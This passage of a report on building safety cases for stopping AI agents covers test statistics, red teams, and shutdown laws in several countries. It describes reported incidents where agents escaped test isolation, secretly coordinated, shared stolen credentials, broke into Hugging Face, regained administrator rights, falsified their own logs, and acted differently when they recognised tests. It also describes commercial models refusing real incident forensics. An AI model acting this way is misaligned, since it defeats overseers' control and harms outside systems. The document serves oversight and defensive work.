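| 90% | 75 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 50% | 293 |
| 20% | 431 |
| None | No number is enough |

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends zeros like those in the last row, which may seem absurd for a stop that has worked thousands of times. It defends them because they show that the assessor has not stated any belief that rules out the unfavourable possibility.

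The method helps most with simple components. Engineers can read the few lines of code that check a payment credential, and perhaps prove them correct, so they may be able to justify 90% confidence that the code has no fault. Nobody can inspect a language model in that way and conclude that it has no fault, so the method helps little with non-interference.

Researchers are applying related methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete its next n tasks without failure, given a stated mix of tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses systems of several agents. For each agent and kind of task, it calculates a range of failure probabilities from many starting assumptions. The range shows how much the estimated probability depends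 on those assumptions, but it leaves out the uncertainty due to a small sample of tests.

The retailer might also need less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that nobody can test a new aircraft type enough to predict safe flight over its whole lifetime. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying, and experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six. If the retailer initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 299 clean drills give a 98% chance (300/306) that the next six stops will all work, while 30 clean drills give an 84% chance (31/37). The retailer could therefore start with a daily spending limit low enough that it could afford a failed stop, and raise the limit as clean drills accumulate.

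### Stress tests and red teams

Random trials are an inefficient way to find a rare weakness. A stress test puts the system under unusual strain, for example by calling for a stop while 20 helpers are starting new jobs and the network is overloaded. A red team is a group of people who try to make the system fail. If either shows that the agent can keep running after a call to stop, the retailer has found a defeater that thousands of ordinary drills might have missed.

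The 3/n rule does not apply when a red team finds no failures. Suppose a team makes 500 attempts to keep the purchasing agent running after a stop, and all of them fail. The rule would put the failure probability below 0.6% only if the attempts were a random sample of emergencies. They are not, and many may be variations on the same few ideas. A trick that nobody on the team thought of could work every time. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that stress testing of software was at best a way to find bugs, and much less a way to measure reliability.

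Testers can concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate a probability if they know how often each kind of case occurs in real use. If only a tenth of emergencies happen at night, the retailer could still hold half its drills then and give those results a tenth of the weight. It cannot weight the red team's attempts this way, because nobody knows how often an agent would try each one.

A failed search can still reduce the retailer's doubts if it has a measure of the team's skill. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent's permissions contain a serious gap. It plants ten similar gaps in a copy of the system, and the team finds eight. If the team would also have an 80% chance of finding a real gap, but finds none, the chance that one exists falls to:

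(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

The 30% figure is a judgement. Ten planted gaps are a small sample, and the team may do much worse on a gap that only the agent would find.

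## Why test results may not hold in deployment

Drills, planted gaps and red teams all measure the purchasing agent under conditions that the retailer's staff have arranged. The safety case makes a claim about days when they have arranged nothing. Five differences can make test results a poor guide to those days:

- Tools and permissions: the live agent can reach accounts, websites and suppliers that a test copy cannot.
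- Length of task: a test run may take ten minutes, but the live agent works for months.
- Number of agents: testers often study one agent at a time, while the live one has up to 20 helpers and deals with other companies' agents.
- Test recognition: a model may behave differently when it takes a situation for a test.
- People: staff may respond more slowly in a real emergency than in a drill.

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence on most of these. It began in a test environment that was less isolated from the outside world than its builders thought.

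### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a routine evaluation of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

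Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those joined the intrusion into Hugging Face.

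| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded a shared service and taken control of it | After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked credentials |
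| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed the evaluations the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | After a third alert, OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

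Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaw, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason the attack ended, however. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and the attack wound down afterwards.

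OpenAI had not promised that these agents would be interruptible in the retailer's sense. But its arrangements would have failed at least five of the retailer's seven premises:

- Noticing: OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion a week after it ended. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen it happen in May.
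- Persistence: the fixes of 5 and 6 July blocked the routes that OpenAI knew about. The agents found another within two days of the fixes.
- Safe state: on 19 July, agents built on a different model used access that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator rights.
- Coverage: OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic.
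- Non-interference: some agents altered the records of their own actions, though nobody had yet ordered them to stop, so the incident is weak evidence about shutdown resistance.

The effect premise held up better. OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July, the same day it decided to do so, and had blocked the evaluation completely by 20 July. Authority is harder to judge. Nobody seems to have lacked the power to stop the evaluation in June, but OpenAI now plans to specify who decides to pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributed the failure to warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

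### Tools and permissions

Testers usually replace an agent's most dangerous tools with harmless imitations. The retailer's test copy might buy from a pretend supplier that only accepts orders. Real suppliers also offer repeat deliveries, saved cards and credit accounts, and any of these lets the live agent start something that the test copy could not. Even 1,796 clean trials on the copy would not show whether staff could stop a repeat delivery.

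Testers may also be wrong about which tools the agent has, as they were in the three intrusions that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these cases. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These figures do not show how often a model would attack a real system if it could, because nobody has published how many of the 141,000 runs had a working connection.

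Deployment can also be safer than the test. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the agent program and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers use. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. So OpenAI's ordinary products are probably less dangerous than the incident suggests.

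The retailer cannot assume that the same factor of 100 applies to its agent, because it uses its own agent program and instructions. It could run the same comparison on its test copy, with the safeguards on and then off. A large difference would be good news, but it would also mean that the safety case depends heavily on the safeguards and that anyone who edits the standing instructions could invalidate it.

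### Longer tasks

OpenAI found that the longer it let its agents work, the more likely they were to explore their surroundings and join the message exchange. Hard tasks had a similar effect. The evaluation has 898 tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

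A retailer's test results may not hold in deployment if every test scenario has a solution. Real purchasing includes requests that nobody can meet, such as an order for 500 units of a discontinued product. A persistent agent might respond by opening accounts with unfamiliar marketplaces until it finds some. The retailer should include impossible orders in its tests and check that the agent gives up and tells someone.

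Long tasks are also riskier simply because they provide more opportunities for something rare to happen. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is one chance in 10,000 that the purchasing agent opens an account that its staff do not know about. A series of 1,796 ten-minute trials would most likely never show this:

0.9999¹⁷⁹⁶ ≈ 0.84

Three months of continuous work contain 12,960 ten-minute periods. The chance that the live agent opens at least one such account in that time is:

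1 − 0.9999¹²⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.73

The tests would find no problems 84% of the time, even though the coverage premise would probably become false before the safety case expired. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. OpenAI's results suggest that the risk rises the longer an agent works on a task it cannot do. If so, short tests are even less informative.

### More agents

The agents in the July incident accomplished things together that none could have done alone. METR found that some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others. Within hours of the first message on the main message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One agent acted as coordinator. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

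An agent that finds a gap in its permissions can also tell other agents about it. During the incident, agents shared credentials that other agents then used in separate runs. For the purchasing agent, this undermines any argument that treats its 20 helpers as independent. If one helper discovers that a marketplace accepts orders without a number and notes this in the shared task list, all 20 may be placing such orders a minute later.

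Testing each helper on its own would not reveal unplanned communication between agents, and testing them in pairs is laborious, since the main agent and 20 helpers make 210 pairs. It is more practical to run the full group in the test copy, with the same shared files and message channels as the live system. Staff should look for any communication that they did not design. OpenAI found after the incident that its agents had already improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that the training had rewarded them for doing so. A developer that checks only whether agents complete their tasks would miss these channels.

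### Models that recognise tests

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed about 8.5 times as often when it described the situation as real as when it described it as a test. If the purchasing agent's model behaves better when it recognises a drill, the retailer's drills will underestimate how often it interferes with attempts to stop it.

A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the drills and never interferes in those. In the remaining drills, and in real emergencies, it interferes with probability p. The rate of interference that staff see in drills is then p × (1 − r). After 1,796 clean drills, the retailer can be 95% confident that this observed rate is at most one in 600, but the bound on p is larger:

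| Share of drills the agent recognises | Upper bound on interference in a real emergency |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 600 |
| 50% | 1 in 300 |
| 90% | 1 in 60 |
| 99% | 1 in 6 |

The retailer would need to know r to use this table, and r is difficult to measure. The obvious method is to count the runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had written this in many runs of all three scenarios. The company also expected that the model often recognised the tests without writing so, and therefore did not trust the results to represent real situations, according to a passage from the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The count therefore gives only a minimum for r, and a model with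 a count of zero might still recognise every test.

In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite error and treated the real world as a test. This was partly the testers' fault, because Claude was connected to the internet while its instructions described a simulation. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. In some of the original runs, however, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

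The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in August, when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. A retailer is unlikely to judge this better than professional testers who have the full record.

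If the retailer makes its drills more realistic, the agent will find them harder to recognise. But an agent that has been through 200 realistic drills, and keeps notes on them, has some reason to take a real emergency for another drill. It might then treat real orders as pretend ones and keep placing them.

The best remedy is to rely less on what the agent believes. A payment service that checks every credential will refuse a revoked one whether or not the agent thinks the emergency is real, so the evidence for that part of the stop hardly depends on whether the agent recognizes a test. Test recognition mainly affects the evidence that the agent won't interfere, which was already the weakest part of the retailer's statistics.

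### Slower people

Stopping the agent is always the right answer in a drill, but in deployment staff first have to work out whether there is an emergency. OpenAI's responders received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the correct evaluation in their own investigation, but were advised that the evaluation could continue. An ordinary stop drill would not have tested that decision. The retailer could test such decisions by mixing planted faults with harmless oddities, such as a genuine bulk order for a new shop, and counting how often staff stop the agent unnecessarily and how often they fail to stop it when they should.

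People may be slow to act even after they recognise an emergency. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At its peak rate, the purchasing agent could place about four million euros of orders in the same time.

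The weekend timing may have contributed. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, and the intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A retailer that holds its drills on weekday mornings would learn little about how well its staff respond on weekends.

Hugging Face's staff also tried to use commercial AI models to reconstruct what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. A drill with invented, harmless data would probably not have triggered the refusals. If the retailer's buyers expect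 an AI assistant to help them in an emergency, they should check that it will accept real evidence of fraud or hacking.

OpenAI has responded by aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and it pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Stopping would then be the default when staff are unsure or do not respond, which reverses the rule that seems to have applied in June. These deadlines would still be far too long for the purchasing agent, which could place 720,000 euros of orders in an hour.

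### Unintended actions on real websites

Some failures never reach the point where someone has to make a decision. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government agencies' sites. In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

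The site's operators marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it probably did little harm. But the police heard about it only 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what its model had done. A stop button would have made no difference, because neither Anthropic nor the police knew that anything had happened.

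In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website that it should have left unsent. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around restrictions when it could not complete a task as given. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. Developers train for persistence because customers want agents that finish difficult work, so the purchasing agent's model probably has some of it too.

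*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing web access protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less like real use, where customers' agents browse the live web. The more tools developers remove to make testing safer, the more a safety case depends on arguing that those tools would not have changed the results.

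### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Individual incidents cannot show how often stops work in general. Perez's study, which found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents, gives a broader view. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that involve AI, and leaves out 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. The 241 incidents in which something did stop the system divide as follows:

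| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in technical stops, which are closest to what the retailer is building, account for 13% of the stops and under 3% of all the incidents. The coding rules are strict, however. In 2016, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

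He also asked what could have stopped each system. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle, though sometimes somebody would first have had to build the technology. His totals imply this breakdown by how autonomously the system acted:

| System | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Technology missing | Legal authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 155 | 190 | 71 | 467 |
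| Assists a human decision | 48 | 103 | 25 | 34 |
| Agent | 38 | 47 | 30 | 5 |

Perez emphasises the last two columns. Among agents, a stop was possible but absent in 35 cases, and in 30 of them the missing element was technical, whereas for other systems it was mostly legal. This supports the retailer's decision to invest in engineering, but the column before them deserves as much attention. In 47 of the 82 incidents in which nobody stopped an agent, a stop was available, so a retailer that builds one but never practises using it would be addressing the smaller problem.

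The agents in the database also differ from the purchasing agent. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Across all 1,213 incidents, Perez found two in which a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The median incident dates from 2024, so this count does not establish that resistance is rare among today's agents.

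The database is also biased because it records only reported harms, and a fault that was stopped quickly and quietly is unlikely to appear in it. If the purchasing agent's spending limit blocks a bad order, for example, probably nobody will report it. The share of all dangerous faults that go unstopped could therefore be much lower than the 80% figure, which describes only reported harms.

The classification of the incidents may also be unreliable. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them without seeing each other's answers. They agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez notes that this measure tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do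 here.

The two models can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a misunderstanding. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the coding in five. He resolved the disagreements about agents himself, and he did not measure how consistently coders would sort gaps into technical and legal ones. The overall pattern held when he kept only the incidents on which both models independently agreed. A few errors would not reverse the split of 30 to 5, but the exact numbers are less reliable than they look.

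### Staged release

The retailer can narrow the gap between tests and deployment by introducing the five differences one at a time. It might first run the live agent with one supplier and no helpers, during office hours only, then add night-time operation, then a few helpers, then more suppliers. If unexpected behaviour appears after a change, staff know where to look first. They also gain experience with real faults while the possible loss is small.

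Each stage of a release has to last long enough for rare problems to appear. An event with one chance in 10,000 every ten minutes happens about once in 69 days, so a two-week stage would miss it 82% of the time. Some problems will also appear only at full scale, as in July, when hundreds of agents found uses for what a few had discovered. Staged release is therefore better at limiting the harm from surprises than at ruling them out.

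The same method suits a restart after an incident. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of a shared service, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Since then it has let models resume one kind of work at a time, with network restrictions and extra monitoring. The retailer's rule for restarting the purchasing agent could require staff to begin with a low spending limit, even when they are confident they have fixed the fault.

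### Stop drills on the live system

A drill on the live agent uses real credentials, real suppliers and whatever the agent has accumulated over months of work. It also delays real purchases and, if handled badly, may leave orders half-finished. The retailer might manage one drill a week, or 13 in three months.

Thirteen live drills without a failure would still leave open a failure rate of up to 21%, so they would be far too little evidence to support the retailer's claim. They are mainly useful for checking the test copy. If the stop fails only once in 600 times, as the trials on the copy suggest, there is only a 2% chance of any failure in 13 live drills. A single failure would therefore be a strong sign that the copy differs from the real system in a way that matters, and staff should find the difference before relying on more results from the copy.

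Real emergencies provide evidence too, but slowly. If the retailer has one a month and the stop works each time, the upper bound on the failure rate after three months is 63%. What staff learn about the causes and response times will be more useful than the number of successes.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

All this evidence depends on accurate records. In July, many agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to change those transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. However, OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the agents' tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and it found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

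The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI kept a second record that the agents could not reach. The retailer should also keep such a record. The agent program's log is useful for learning what the model was attempting, but evidence that the agent has stopped should come from the payment service, the ordering service and cloud provider C, which record what reached them.

Taking away the agent's permission to edit those logs may not be enough, because agents can create administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI removed 22 such accounts when it cleaned up on 20 July. A log is safer when another organisation holds it, because an agent that takes over the retailer's systems still cannot change the bank's records. Logs also have to be short enough for someone to read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described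 as often unreliable.

### Incident reports

OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed the other's information to identify the source of the July intrusion. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found the three intrusions it reported on 30 July. OpenAI had disclosed a smaller incident the day before that announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, after which OpenAI paused the model. A developer or deployer writing a safety case can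 use such reports as a list of defeaters that others have already found to be real.

Published findings are incomplete because companies decide what to investigate and what to publish. METR's investigators did not take payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

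The retailer can set up a small version of this exchange for itself. Its suppliers may see a strange order before its own staff do, and developer A may learn from another customer that a model has started opening accounts. Contracts could require the suppliers and developer A to report such things within a day to a named person who is allowed to pause the agent.

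## What laws and company policies require

Few laws impose such reporting duties, so the retailer would have to write them into its contracts. Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI agent either. For each law or policy, the writer of a safety case needs to know whether there has to be a way to stop the agent, who may order a stop, and whether anyone has to demonstrate that it works.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI as they stood in early October 2026. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and some of these have little to do with dangerous agents. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Only the laws of the European Union, Korea and Vietnam provide for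 stopping an AI system while it is running.

| Law or policy | Must a stop exist? | Who may order one? | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | The deployer's own overseers; regulators can only force a withdrawal or recall | Only in documents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | The European Commission, by withdrawal or recall | No |
| Korea's 2020 act | The minister may recommend it | The head of any central government agency | No |
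| Vietnam's AI law | Only by implication | The competent state agency | No |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a US bill) | Yes | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Only after an order |
| Leading developers' safety frameworks | No | The developer | No |

None of the 40 covers the agent program's server, the processors or the power supply, which are three of the six stop sites. None sets the order for stopping an agent's parts or specifies who may restart the agent and on what evidence.

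### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider, roughly the company that offers the system under its own name, must build this in and, before the system goes on the market, describe the oversight measures in technical documents. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance.

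The Act does not define a safe state or set a time limit. A button that halts the model but leaves in place a job scheduled for 2 a.m. might satisfy the wording, though a regulator or court could decide otherwise.

Article 14 probably does not apply to the purchasing agent, because buying stock is not one of the high-risk uses. It would apply if the retailer bought an agent that screens job applicants. If the retailer then substantially modified that agent, it would take over the provider's duties, including the duty to provide a way to stop the agent. The original provider would still owe the retailer cooperation and technical access, but Perez points out that under the Act this help is meant for proving compliance, not for stopping the system. The legal duty can therefore pass to a company less able to carry it out.

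Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer often has no independent way to discover the risk. The suspension also applies only to that deployer, so the same system may keep running at every other company that uses it.

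National authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. They may give the provider up to 15 working days to comply. Authorities cannot press the Article 14 stop button themselves, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The original timetable applied the high-risk duties to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these systems to as late as December 2027, so a deployer's supplier may not yet have to provide a way to stop the system.

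General-purpose models, such as the one developer A supplies, come under separate rules. Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply. Signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory judges what is acceptable. One of the risks listed in the Code is that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

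Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could be the first serious test of the Act. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would not extend to an incident like the one in July.

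### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korean law has included an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a company that develops, uses or provides an AI service to activate the shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

Korean law does much less to ensure that a shutdown mechanism exists. The science minister may publish minimum protection measures, including emergency shutdown, and recommend that companies adopt them. A company that ignored the recommendation might argue that lacking a shutdown mechanism is good cause for not shutting down. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister investigate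 and then order a company to end a violation, but it mentions emergency shutdown only as a subject for research funding.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it. The responsible state agency can demand a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can also act before an incident if it decides that a system poses a risk of serious harm, but only during a transition period of 12 to 18 months.

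The Korean trigger would not cover the purchasing agent's duplicate orders, because they endanger no one's life. The Vietnamese trigger would cover them only if the authorities counted a financial loss as a serious incident. These limits seem reasonable for a public power, but they mean the retailer cannot rely on the state to deal with the problem.

China's two binding measures mostly cover content and consumer services. Unlike the other laws, the 2026 measure, on AI that imitates human conversation, requires a provider that limits or stops its service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records. A safety case should include this duty even where the law does not, because without records, staff at the retailer could not list the agent's unfinished orders.

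### American laws and the California order

No US federal law requires AI systems to have a way to be shut down. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models, but it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In September, the president signed an accord with executives of six companies on internal controls and outside audits, but it does not cover shutting systems down.

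State laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

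Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the model. The reporting duty also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers should be free to look for such behaviour, but the most serious loss of control so far began in a test.

Illinois comes closest to requiring developers to demonstrate that they can stop an AI agent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will have little reason to test whether it can stop an agent, because the main frameworks include no commitment to be able to do so.

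California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

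On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived part of it. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order instructs state agencies to draft rules. The order does not yet require any company to build anything. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the proposals under consideration include a mandatory emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent verifiers working inside the companies. The verifiers could matter more than the shutoff because they could check whether it works.

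### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

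The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something nobody intended that causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage.
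- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These thresholds are very uneven, since ten deaths is a high bar but agents often pursue unintended goals. Read literally, the last definition could cover a purchasing agent that started stockpiling printer paper without being asked. Officials would then have to rely on the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

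The order would go to developer A. The retailer would not be a covered company, because it does not offer its agent to anyone else. A controls only the model, so "shutdown" in the bill means less than it does for the retailer, which also has to stop everything the agent has started.

The bill has stronger proof requirements than any law now in force. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or other means. But no company would have to demonstrate its shutdown capability before an emergency. The department could investigate and issue subpoenas, and it would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. A company could still fail to maintain the capability for years, and the department might find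 out only when the first order arrived. Penalties would be up to 2 million dollars a day for most violations and 20 million for disobeying an emergency order.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count under the bill's definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The definition could be read to include what the agents did after leaving the test, but revising it to cover any effect on an outside system would easily remove the doubt.

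At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that the Democrats will control both chambers, and that President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if this happened.

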